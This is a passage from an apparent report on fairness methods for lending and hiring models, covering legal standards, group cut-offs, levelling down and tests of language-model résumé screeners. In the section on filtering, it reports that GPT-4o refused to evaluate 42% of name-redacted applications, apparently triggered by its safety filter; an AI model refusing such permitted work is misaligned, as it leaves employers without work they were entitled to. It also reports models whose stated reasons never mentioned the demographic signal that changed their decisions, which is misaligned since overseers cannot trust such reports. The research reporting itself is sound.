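The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion requires an alternative to be "equally effective". Of the candidates in the table, only the model with a new random seed would meet this standard. The Office reasons that refusing an alternative with no downside suggests a discriminatory motive, whereas an employer that refuses a costlier or less effective one probably does so because of the cost or the loss of effectiveness.

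Other authorities have been more flexible. According to the monitor's 2022 report, federal examination procedures for lenders referred to an "approximately equally effective" alternative. The Department of Housing and Urban Development declined to require equal effectiveness in its 2013 rule on housing discrimination. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should choose the procedure with less adverse impact when two are "substantially equally valid".

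The Office takes its wording from *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, which the Supreme Court decided on 5 June 1989. As Black and colleagues point out, the 1991 statute tells courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. The Office can reply that *Wards Cove* quotes a 1988 opinion on the relevance of cost, but only a plurality of the justices joined that part of the 1988 opinion. The case for tolerating a small loss is therefore stronger than the Office suggests, though no court appears to have settled how small the loss must be for a machine-learning model.

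The opinion also leaves an employer that does search facing two legal risks. If it finds an equally effective model with a smaller racial gap and rejects it, the rejection can be evidence of discrimination. If it adopts the model to reduce the gap, it has acted to alter the racial balance, which the Office also considers discrimination. An employer that never searches avoids both risks unless a claimant finds the alternative.

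Few explicit duties to search for a less discriminatory model remain. The Uniform Guidelines make a reasonable search for alternatives part of validating an employment test, but the EEOC wants to rescind them. Under the Fair Housing Act, a claimant can still defeat a mortgage lender's justified practice by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists, so the lender has a reason to search first. Regulation B no longer gives the lender that reason for unsecured loans, so any pressure to search there has to come from state law. Laufer and colleagues list New Jersey's January 2025 guidance among statements in which officials tell firms to search.

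In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included failing to test its models for disparate impact (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's school, which the state said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest agreed to stop using that variable, adopt written policies on AI and report regularly to the state. No court ruled on the allegations, but testing the model without the school variable would have shown how much accuracy the lender would lose by reducing the disparity.

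## Adjusting decisions after training

A lender that buys its model from a vendor may be unable to retrain it or search for a better one, but it can still change how it turns scores into decisions. The simplest change is to give each group its own cut-off. Some fairness constraints also require the lender to decide certain cases partly at random. Hardt and colleagues worked out both techniques in the paper that introduced equalized odds. The lender needs past borrowers' scores, groups and outcomes to set such a rule, and each new applicant's score and group to apply it. Using the applicant's group conflicts with Regulation B's ban on considering race or sex.

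### Group cut-offs and random decisions

Each cut-off gives a group one true positive rate and one false positive rate. Lowering the cut-off raises both, because more repayers and more defaulters get loans. Plotting the first rate against the second for every cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from 0% on both rates, when the lender refuses everyone, to 100% on both, when it approves everyone. The better the score separates repayers from defaulters, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner, where every repayer and no defaulter gets a loan.

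Each group has its own curve. For demographic parity, the lender moves the cut-offs until the selection rates match. For equal opportunity, it picks points at the same height on the two curves. The invented lender's cut-offs already do this, with a true positive rate of 75% in both groups. Equalized odds is harder because both groups must be at the same point, and the curves may not meet at a useful one. At a true positive rate of 75%, the false positive rate is 28.1% in group A and 12.5% in group B. The lender's scores don't separate A's repayers from A's defaulters well enough to bring A to B's point, but the lender can bring B to A's point by ignoring the model some of the time.

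Suppose the lender keeps the model's decision for a group B applicant with probability $q$, and otherwise approves her with probability $r$. Each of B's rates then becomes

$$\text{new rate}=q\times\text{old rate}+(1-q)\times r$$

Setting $r$ to 0.75 leaves the true positive rate at 75% whatever $q$ is. The false positive rate must rise to 28.1%, and solving 0.125$q$ + 0.75(1 − $q$) = 0.281 gives $q$ = 0.75.

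| Group B | Model's decisions | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 28.1% |
| Approved and repay | 300 | 300 |
| Approved and default | 75 | 169 |
| All approved | 375 | 469 |
| Precision | 80% | 64% |

The lender now meets equalized odds, but only by making worse decisions about group B. On average, the adjustment denies loans to 19 good borrowers whom the model had approved and gives loans to 19 whom the model had refused. It also gives loans to about 98 more people who will default, and denies them to five others who would have defaulted.

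The lender can do this less crudely if it has the scores themselves. Suppose a strict cut-off of 700 gives group B a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, and a lenient cut-off of 550 gives 90% and 51.25%. Using each cut-off half the time produces the same 75% and 28.1%. Everyone above 700 gets a loan, nobody below 550 does, and a coin toss decides the rest. The strongest applicants no longer risk a random refusal, but in this example about 40% of group B would face the coin toss. Several pairs of cut-offs can give the same result, so Hardt and colleagues chose the pair with the fewest people between them.

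Identical applicants can get different answers, as with the reductions method's randomised classifier. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), imagine a bank clerk who decides every loan by tossing a coin, which is unfair to individuals even though it puts no group at a disadvantage. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) examines the morality of randomised cut-offs separately from that of group-specific ones. Under the lender's rule, only applicants in group B are subject to randomised decisions.

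### What the adjustment costs

The adjustment in the table is only one way to equalise the lender's error rates, and the best choice depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose one default costs as much as 3.5 good loans earn. The original decisions make money, since they produce 1,200 good loans and the 300 defaults cost only as much as 1,050 good loans earn. After the adjustment, the 394 defaults cost as much as 1,378 good loans earn. If the lender has only the model's yes-or-no decisions, the most profitable way to meet equalized odds is then to refuse everyone.

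Hardt and colleagues calculated the cost of fairness constraints to a lender, using a 2003 sample of 301,536 US credit scores covering four racial groups. They assumed the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers don't default. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. These percentages are illustrative, because "default" here meant falling behind on any account, which is much more common than defaulting on a new loan. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the group whose scores were least informative.

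They regard part of this cost as an advantage. When a lender maximises profit, a small group with uninformative scores bears the consequences of the lender's poor predictions. Under equalized odds, the lender loses money until it predicts better for that group, so it has a reason to collect better data. This works only if the lender can improve its predictions, and a lender using a vendor's model may not be able to.

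Hardt and colleagues also prove that if the original score is close to the best possible, adjusting it is nearly as good as any other way of meeting the constraint. But they recommend adjusting the score only when better data and input variables are no longer an option.

Group cut-offs can also either correct a biased score or give one group a preference, depending on why the groups' scores differ. Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios in which groups, scores and outcomes have exactly the same statistics. In one, the score relies partly on a stand-in for group membership, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, and the adjustment removes its influence. In the other, the score is simply income, which directly determines repayment, and the adjustment favours the poorer group to compensate. The lender can't tell these cases apart from the statistics alone, so it has to know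 what the inputs mean.

### Borderline cases and rules without the attribute

Reject-option classification, which Faisal Kamiran and co-workers proposed in 2012, changes only decisions in a band around the cut-off, where the model's predictions are least certain. Within that band, the lender approves everyone in the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone in the other. Suppose the lender normally approves applicants with at least a 50% chance of repaying and sets the band at 45% to 55%. If 150 of group A's approvals and 100 of group B's refusals fall in the band, approvals drop to 975 in A and rise to 475 in B. The impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.97.

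This reduces accuracy only slightly because the model was nearly guessing about these people. If their chances average 52.5% in group A and 47.5% in group B, the lender makes about 12 more errors in 3,000 decisions. But the rule amounts to a cut-off of 55% for group A and 45% for group B, so it raises the same legal problem as any other rule that sets different cut-offs for different groups.

A lender that can't use the attribute at decision time could look for a single cut-off that meets the constraint. It would need to know people's groups only in the past data it uses to measure the gap. With a lower cut-off, it might approve 1,400 people in group A and 580 in group B, for a ratio of 0.83. But that is 480 more loans than before, and the extra loans go to applicants with higher predicted risk.

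Another option, FairMask, trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from an applicant's other details, then gives the main model this prediction instead of the real attribute at decision time. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared FairMask with seven other methods on five datasets. Across 32 tasks with one protected attribute, the advantaged groups' selection rates averaged 14.1 percentage points above the disadvantaged groups'. FairMask reduced this difference to 11.2 points, while Hardt and colleagues' equalized-odds adjustment reduced it to 7.3. Neither method targets selection rates directly, so this is only a rough comparison. A lender that used FairMask to predict race would still be basing decisions on race, although on an estimate of it.

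### One threshold method in eight evaluations

A lender can apply group cut-offs with free software, such as the ThresholdOptimizer in the Fairlearn toolkit. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, by Nithin Narla, tested this tool in eight evaluations, with data ranging from criminal justice to student grades. Narla trained two or three standard types of model for each evaluation, giving 21 pairs of model and dataset, and measured the difference in selection rates between the most and least favoured groups.

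The demographic-parity setting narrowed this gap in 9 of the 14 pairs where it started above 20 percentage points. It widened the gap in 3 of the 4 pairs where it started below 5 points. Part of this pattern would probably appear with any method, because a gap of half a point has almost no room to shrink. But some of the failures were measurement problems:

| Data and model | Gap before → after (points) | With a better check |
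|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 35.1 → 3.0 | not needed |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7, without tiny groups |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8, without tiny groups |
| Student grades, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.5 → 0.7, with held-out data |
| Health survey, random forest | 8.9 → 25.3 | 8.6 → 3.7, with held-out data |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 → 3.1 | none reported |

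The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so one person's prediction could change a group's rate from 0% to 100%. After Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 test records, 13 of the 14 large gaps narrowed. Excluding small groups makes the averages more reliable, but the results then don't show how the method treats people in those groups.

The two random forests failed for another reason. They had almost memorised their training records, and the tool had chosen its cut-offs on those same records, where the scores looked far more certain than they would on new people. Choosing the cut-offs on held-out data reversed both failures but made the improvements smaller for the other two types of model.

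An adjustment can also bring the ratio between groups' predicted rates close to 1 while drastically changing the predictions for every group. In data from the US platform Lending Club, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income band as for the highest. After the adjustment, the ratio was 0.97, but the predicted default rate had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income band, twice the actual rate of 20%. A lender that refused everyone predicted to default would have turned away similar shares of each band, but ten times as many people as before the adjustment.

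The constraint may not have caused all of that rise. The original models used a standard cut-off, while the tool set cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of defaulters and non-defaulters a model classifies correctly. When defaults are uncommon, maximising balanced accuracy leads a model to predict more of them, even without a fairness constraint. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would require a model with cut-offs set to maximise balanced accuracy but no fairness constraint, which the study didn't include.

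The study has other limits. It has a single author, and two of its eight evaluations use the same law-school data. Counting those data once changes the main result from 9 of 14 to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which version is kept. All four nearly fair pairs come from two lending datasets, where the groups are types of business in one and income bands in the other, so none involves race or sex. The study also tested monitoring after release only on simulated drift. The evidence is therefore stronger for checking results on held-out data and on groups of adequate size than for any particular gap below which a lender should leave its model unadjusted.

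Randomisation also made identical runs give different results until Narla set a fixed seed for the tool's random draws. A lender using such a tool would have to record the seed so that it could later reproduce a decision to refuse someone.

### Levelling down

A lender can meet a fairness constraint just by treating the better-off group worse. A model trained on bank-marketing data did this in tests by Zafar and colleagues. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), argue that this "levelling down" is common in fairness methods and usually goes unreported. A cancer-screening clinic, for example, could equalise detection rates between groups by missing more cancers in the group where detection works best. The objection comes from political philosophy. Derek Parfit named it in a 1991 lecture, as Temkin notes in *Egalitarianism Defended*.

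The lender could level down both groups. In group A, it could refuse a random third of the people the model approves, which would lower the true positive rate to 50% and the false positive rate to 18.75%. It could match those rates in group B by approving a random 62.5% of the people the model approves and 12.5% of those it refuses. Equalized odds would hold exactly, but approvals would fall from 1,125 to 750 in A and from 375 to about 313 in B.

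Estimates of how often this happens depend on what researchers count as a loss. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) applied equalized-odds cut-offs to four prediction tasks built from US census data. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points for the whole population and 3.2 points for the worst-served group. Tomar concludes that the method mostly made predictions worse for everyone instead of shifting harm onto one subgroup. Of the cases in which the method narrowed a race or sex gap, only 1.7% stayed within one point of the original accuracy, so an organisation that checked accuracy would have rejected most of these models.

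Chen, Li and colleagues looked at favourable decisions instead and found that these shifted from advantaged to disadvantaged groups. With the equalized-odds adjustment, the average selection rate rose from 34.8% to 39.2% in disadvantaged groups and fell from 48.9% to 46.5% in advantaged ones. But in the disadvantaged groups, the true positive rate rose by only 2.5 percentage points, while the false positive rate rose by 5.7. Much of the gain therefore went to people who did not have the outcome the model was meant to predict, like the invented lender's 94 additional defaulters. Unlike a loan that ends in default, an extra job interview probably benefits the person even if she doesn't get the job.

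Levelling down has also occurred in a working system. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers certain ads to reduce differences in which groups see them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the change improved results on the settlement's compliance measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. Simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggest that requiring a platform to show as many of these ads as before could remedy this, because at least one group would then benefit from the constraint.

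Most defenders of equality also value people's welfare, so they can reply to the objection that levelling down improves equality but makes matters worse overall. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that this reply leaves equality with very little weight if inequality is measured by adding up the differences between people. Suppose the best-off of 1,001 people loses one unit of welfare but remains the best off. The differences between her and the others shrink by 1,000 units in total. For this never to count as an improvement overall, a unit of inequality must matter less than a thousandth as much as a unit of welfare.

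Pluralists accept that leveling down may make the result worse overall, so their reply gives a lender little reason to do it. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality constraints with minimum rates for every group. With a minimum approval rate of 45%, the hypothetical lender would approve just enough more people in group B to meet the four-fifths benchmark, and could keep group A's approval rate unchanged. It would still need to check that the additional borrowers can repay.

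Hertweck and colleagues answer that a minimum can leave an injustice in place. If every group must reach 80% on some measure, one group could be at 80% and another at 99%, and a difference that large may itself be a sign of unfair treatment. This is a good reason to keep measuring the gap even when the lender enforces only a minimum. In a related approach, Chen, Li and colleagues applied the best-performing method in their comparison only to disadvantaged groups. These groups gained, the others lost nothing, and the overall selection rate was only about one percentage point higher than when the method applied to everyone.

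That approach works only if an organisation can make more favourable decisions, which it can't do when the number of places is fixed. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a similar limit in colleges, which buy software to predict which students may drop out but have advisers with time to contact only some of them. Using 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, the researchers tested six adjustments that a college could make without access to the vendor's model. The adjustments shifted errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities, and small, marginalised groups remained poorly served. Two of the adjustments favoured groups that already had an advantage, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

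## Where to intervene and how the stages interact

Because impact ratios multiply, several decisions that each meet the four-fifths benchmark can form a process that doesn't. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and the employer screens their résumés before interviewing those who pass:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the résumé screen | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 680 of 1,000 (68%) | 0.85 |
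| Pass the interview | 400 of 800 (50%) | 289 of 680 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| Hired, out of all applicants | 40% | 28.9% | 0.72 |

A third step with a ratio of 0.85 would lower the total to 0.61.

The ratios multiply because the interview's ratio is calculated only from people who reached the interview. If the employer measured each step's pass rates on all applicants, equal rates at each step would not guarantee equal rates overall. Suppose a written test and a practical test would each pass half of each group. In group A, the same people tend to do well on both, so 40% pass both. In group B, the two results are unrelated, so only 25% do. The ratio of group B's overall pass rate to group A's is therefore 0.625, although the ratio for each test is 1.

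Dwork and Ilvento (2018) showed in *Fairness Under Composition* that steps that are fair on their own can form an unfair system, and that steps that look unfair can sometimes combine into a fair one. They worked mainly with individual fairness, which limits how much two similar people's chances of a given outcome may differ. When a student needs both college admission and enough financial aid, for example, fairness in each decision does not guarantee that the combined outcome is fair.

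The difference between two borrowers' chances can also widen when they need only one approval out of several. Suppose the rule lets their chances differ by at most 10 percentage points, and every bank approves one borrower 30% of the time and the other 20%. If both apply to two banks, their chances of getting at least one loan are 51% and 36%, a difference of 15 points. With ten banks the difference shrinks to 8 points, because both borrowers are likely to get a loan somewhere. Dwork and Ilvento prove that adding another fair bank keeps the system fair if the existing banks form a fair system, every applicant has at least a 50% chance of getting a loan from them, and the new bank also gives everyone at least a 50% chance.

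When decisions compete, one can also produce unequal outcomes for people the other treats alike. Suppose a job advertiser bids 80% of the time to show its ad to each of two equally qualified people. A household-goods advertiser, which wins whenever it bids, bids 50% of the time for the first person and 10% for the second. The first person then sees the job ad 40% of the time and the second 72%. Dwork and Ilvento propose that the platform pick one advertiser at random before either bids. With even odds, each person sees the job ad 40% of the time, but the platform shows fewer ads overall.

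Bidding more for women could hide the problem. If household-goods advertisers bid most for new mothers, the extra job ads will go mainly to other women. Men and women may then see job ads at equal rates while mothers still miss them, and the job advertiser may not be allowed to collect the data on parenthood that would reveal the gap.

### Tracing a disparity to its cause

A failed test of the final outcome doesn't show which step to change. In their 2023 survey, Black and colleagues recommend a pipeline-aware approach, in which builders list the choices at every stage that could have produced the disparity, try an alternative to each plausible one, and measure again until the result is acceptable. They argue that forcing a fairness measure onto the finished model can leave the cause in place and reduce accuracy unnecessarily. In the hospital score, for example, builders could remove the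 cause of the disparity by predicting illness instead of cost. Similarly, in US tax audits, a model that predicts the amount of misreported tax selects very different taxpayers from one that predicts whether the amount exceeds a threshold.

The survey's own experiment mainly shows that tracing a harm to its causes is hard. After a 45-minute lecture with examples, 37 students who had taken a machine-learning course spent half an hour explaining a harm in a field such as lending or child welfare. One group blamed a child-welfare tool's harm to Black communities on its having only three racial categories, an explanation Black and colleagues considered implausible. Others proposed vague remedies, such as collecting more comprehensive data. This was a short exercise in one class, so it is weak evidence of how experienced teams would do.

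Existing research offers such teams limited help. Only 17% of the roughly 300 papers that dealt with a stage of the pipeline offered a way to measure whether a choice would cause unfairness. Very few studied how choices interact, though one found that collecting extra examples to correct sampling bias can make a model less fair if the labels are biased too. *Cascaded Debiasing* (2022) examined the cumulative effect of several fairness methods but left the effects on subgroups such as Black women to later work.

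Interactions matter because the best change at one stage may depend on another. Suppose the invented lender had begun by predicting "ever missed a payment" and dropping incomplete applications, and then measured the impact ratio for each combination of choices:

| | Drops incomplete applications | Fills in missing incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts "ever missed a payment" | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Predicts "failed to repay the loan" | 0.68 | 0.66 |

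Each change helps on its own, but if the lender adopts both, it ends up with 0.66, compared with 0.68 from changing only the label. Testing every combination of ten such choices would mean training 1,024 models, so in practice a team has to guess which ones interact.

Black and colleagues also expected this approach to face less legal scrutiny than fairness constraints, because builders can limit their use of group data to comparing models. That advantage is smaller if courts accept the Office of Legal Counsel's objection to neutral changes made for racial reasons.

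### Head-to-head comparisons

When a team can't find or remove the cause, it has to pick a fairness method. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) compared one method that repairs the data and three that change the training, using ten random training-test splits of each of five datasets. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and a single method's fairness varied widely between splits. On census data, Zafar and colleagues' covariance limit seemed to offer the best balance between accuracy and equal treatment of the sexes, but its impact ratio was so unstable that Friedler and colleagues thought it might be a poor choice.

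Some of that instability comes from small test sets. The *Ricci* dataset of promotion results, for example, has 118 people, which leaves about 39 for testing. Even with 1,000 test applicants, the invented lender's gap in selection rates would have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, so a true gap of 19 points could easily be measured as 13 or 25. *FairPrep* attributes much of the variation in earlier studies to untuned model settings. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of training-stage methods, reports that minor differences in data preparation can also change results significantly.

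Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, ran a much larger comparison of 12 methods, some in several versions, for 17 in total. They used eight tasks from five datasets and seven types of model, and repeated each combination 50 times with a new random division of the data. Across four fairness measures, the methods significantly narrowed the gap between groups in 46% of cases on average. They did so in 59% of cases for selection rates but only 24% for overall error rates. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of cases, and in a quarter of the scenarios both fairness and performance got worse.

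Reweighing had the best overall trade-off between fairness and performance in a study by Chen and colleagues. They measured each method against a crude baseline that replaces a random share of the model's predictions with the more common answer, which narrows gaps between groups by making the model worse for everyone. Reweighing beat this baseline or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of cases. The worst method, a version of equalized odds designed to keep scores calibrated, did so in 13%.

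Methods that change the data were also the most dependable at narrowing gaps. All four from IBM's toolkit did so in more than half of the scenarios, compared with one of the four training-stage versions and two of the seven decision-stage versions. But the order depended heavily on the measure, as these average ranks among the 17 methods show (lower is better):

| Method | Selection-rate gap | True-positive-rate gap | Error-rate gap | Accuracy |
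|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair representations (data) | 2 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| Reweighing (data) | 5 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Adversarial training (training) | 10 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| Reject option, selection-rate version (decision) | 4 | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| Equalized-odds adjustment (decision) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

A different stage performed best when Angelozzi and Arcolezi trained models on synthetic data with differential privacy. Differential privacy adds noise so that one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. A privacy budget $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 allows a change of about 5%, and a budget of 1 allows a factor of 2.7. They tested eight fairness methods on four datasets, with three types of model, twelve budgets from 0.05 to 20, and 20 random seeds. Compared with using no fairness method on the same synthetic data, the methods reduced the gap between groups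 in true positive rates by an average of 11.9 percentage points and the gap in selection rates by 8.8, but widened the gap in accuracy by 2.

To compare the stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi used a score that is better when it is lower:

$$S=\sqrt{\tfrac12(1-U)^2+\tfrac12 m^2}$$

Here $U$ is accuracy or the F1 score, and $m$ is the gap in either true positive rates or selection rates. Decision-stage methods beat data-stage methods in 72.8% of paired comparisons and training-stage methods in 79.2%. Their average lead over data-stage methods was 0.02, about the same as narrowing the gap from 20 percentage points to 16 at 80% accuracy. The comparison uses each stage's best method in each setting, but a lender would have to choose a method in advance.

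Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that decision-stage methods did well because they adjust predictions directly and don't have to learn a correction from noisy records. These methods were tuned on real records that the privacy guarantee didn't cover, but they still performed best when tuned on privacy-protected records instead. The choice of data generator also affected the results. With a second generator, performance stayed well below what models achieved on real data, even with weak privacy protection.

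The reductions method, which acts during training, matched or beat reweighing in its developers' own tests in 2018, so each stage has come out ahead in at least one comparison. The studies differ in their data, their measures and their criteria for judging which method is best. The two larger ones agree that fair representations equalise selection rates but greatly reduce performance, and that the calibrated version of equalized odds is unreliable. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because they used the same toolkit and shared two datasets. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* notes this habit in comparative studies generally.

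### How later steps undo earlier ones

These benchmarks evaluate only the model's decisions, but someone may later change the cut-off. Suppose a fair representation produces credit scores that average 600 in both groups and follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 50 in group A and 100 in group B. A cut-off of 600 approves half of each group. If the credit manager raises it to 650 during a recession, the lender approves 16% of group A and 31% of group B, and the impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.51.

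A vendor can cause a similar change without the lender's knowledge. If the vendor retrains the model and group B's scores fall by an average of 30 points, only 38% of group B meets the original cut-off of 600, for a ratio of 0.76. The lender could detect the new version by regularly rescoring a fixed set of old applications. Models can also change faster than reviewers can assess them, as Upstart's did.

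People who override the model may matter more than either, but the evidence on them is limited and conflicting. The online workers described earlier added bias, the child-welfare staff reduced a disparity, and the hospital's doctors changed little. The difference may depend on whether people have relevant information that the model lacks. In their survey, Black and colleagues found no paper with a technique for correcting bias that human decision-makers introduce.

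Overrides can break a constraint even when they reverse the same number of decisions in each group. Suppose the invented lender adjusts its model to approve 1,125 people in group A and 450 in group B, making the ratio of approval rates exactly 0.80. Loan officers then reverse 45 approvals in each group. Approval rates fall to 54% and 40.5%, and the ratio drops to 0.75, because 45 reversals affect a larger share of the smaller group. To detect this, the lender has to record both the model's recommendation and the final decision.

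### Choosing where to start

The rankings of methods depend on the measure used, so a team should decide which gap it needs to reduce before it looks at methods. If it suspects that its labels reflect biased past decisions, reweighing is sensible to try first because it seldom reduces performance much and doesn't require an applicant's group at the time of decision. A team that can't retrain its model, or has only noisy synthetic data, has more reason to adjust decisions. But the best methods for doing so need each applicant's group, and Regulation B largely prevents US lenders from using them.

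A lender should compare candidate methods on its own data, because benchmarks can't establish how much a method will help with its own applicants. It should use the same 20 or so random splits for every method, then test the best one on applicants whose data it has not yet used. Because the splits overlap, 20 similar results are weaker evidence than 20 independent ones would be. The lender also needs to run a trial with real loan officers, because past data can't show how they would respond to a new model's recommendations.

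The lender could use the "selection contract" that Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues propose in *FAIRPLAI* (2025) to document the tolerance it set beforehand and its final choice. Their system translates a request for "strict" fairness into a gap of at most 3 percentage points, and a request for "lenient" fairness into a gap of at most 10. If several methods qualify and none consistently performs best, the lender may as well use the one it can most easily explain to applicants and regulators.

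## Language models that make decisions or build pipelines

The methods so far assume a model trained on an organisation's own past cases. An organisation can skip that training by using a large language model, which has already learned from vast amounts of general text. It gives the model a job description, a résumé and a question. Suppose the invented lender screens applicants for loan-officer jobs this way. It has no training set to reweigh, and if the model answers only "interview" or "reject", it has no score to threshold. The lender writes its rule as a sentence, such as "do not consider race or sex", and must decide where to put it.

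### Getting a score from a language model

A lender can ask a language model for a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six ways of asking models to assess résumés, using four models that anyone can download (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B). The test set was 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs, made by adding or removing up to three qualifications. Scores out of 100 reflected these changes better than yes-or-no answers did. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted that version every time it had to answer yes or no.

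The same score means different things from different models. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron and 73 for the other two. If the lender switched models and kept its old cut-off, it could interview far more or far fewer people, and its impact ratio could change too. Asking the model to compare two résumés is even riskier. Nemotron and DeepSeek picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it was listed first.

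Most tests of language models in hiring keep the résumé the same and change only the name or another sign of the applicant's group. These tests measure disparate treatment, so a model can pass them and still have a disparate impact. If 60% of group A's applicants and 40% of group B's have a degree, a screener that advances only applicants with degrees has an impact ratio of 0.67, even if it ignores names.

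### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest place to put the rule is the prompt, the text the model receives with each application. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how well this works. They took about 110 real IT résumés, varied the names to suggest different races and sexes, and asked models whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair-hiring principles. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open-weight models from the Gemma and Mistral families.

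With a bare prompt, the instructions reduced the gaps to almost nothing. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture description from its careers page. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. In Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

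The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's culture description was responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same when they removed it. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test its prompt, find no gap, and later introduce one through an edit unrelated to race.

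Instructions were also unreliable in other tests. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score 60 Japanese-format résumés from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference overall. It weakened the preference somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but strengthened it in Llama 3.3. *RupeeBias* (2026), which tested economic advice for people in India, found that asking for a fair and unbiased response usually helped, but the effect depended heavily on the model. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), neither asking for an explanation nor adding a statement in favour of diversity reliably narrowed gender gaps.

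### A second model that checks or filters

The lender could give the rule to a separate model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy and a piece of content, classifies the content under the policy and gives its reasoning. The organisation can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI designed it mainly for moderating online content, but an employer could use it to check each rejection for forbidden reasons.

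Such a check would catch a rejection that mentions an applicant's pregnancy. It would probably miss the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, because the screening models never gave race or sex as a reason. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned that signal. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o also found no such reasons in other models' explanations. Only a comparison across many applicants revealed the pattern.

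A second model may be more useful for removing information before the screening model sees it. Hoffstedde and colleagues used OpenAI's Privacy Filter to replace every name with a placeholder, which eliminated nearly all of the preference for women. But GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the filtered applications, apparently because the placeholder triggered the model's safety filter. Removing names also leaves other clues to an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory.

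### Fine-tuning and internal edits

An organisation with access to a model's weights (the numbers set during training) can try to build the rule into the model, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. The best evidence on the side effects of fine-tuning comes from the general training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations, asking each model to choose between two applicants whose résumés stated their sex, race and disability status. The assistants selected women 13% more often than comparable men and Black applicants 8% more often than white ones, but disabled applicants 6% less often than others.

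In ten before-and-after comparisons, this training made the advantages for women and Black applicants about five times as large, and the penalty for disability two and a half times as large. But the models barely responded to anything in a résumé beforehand, and the same training made the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to qualifications, the two advantages grew by only about 10% to 50%, and the disability penalty shrank. Still, general training didn't teach the models to ignore these attributes. In the one model family whose training data is public, safety examples that argued for a group's equal standing covered disability 40% less often than race, which may explain part of the difference.

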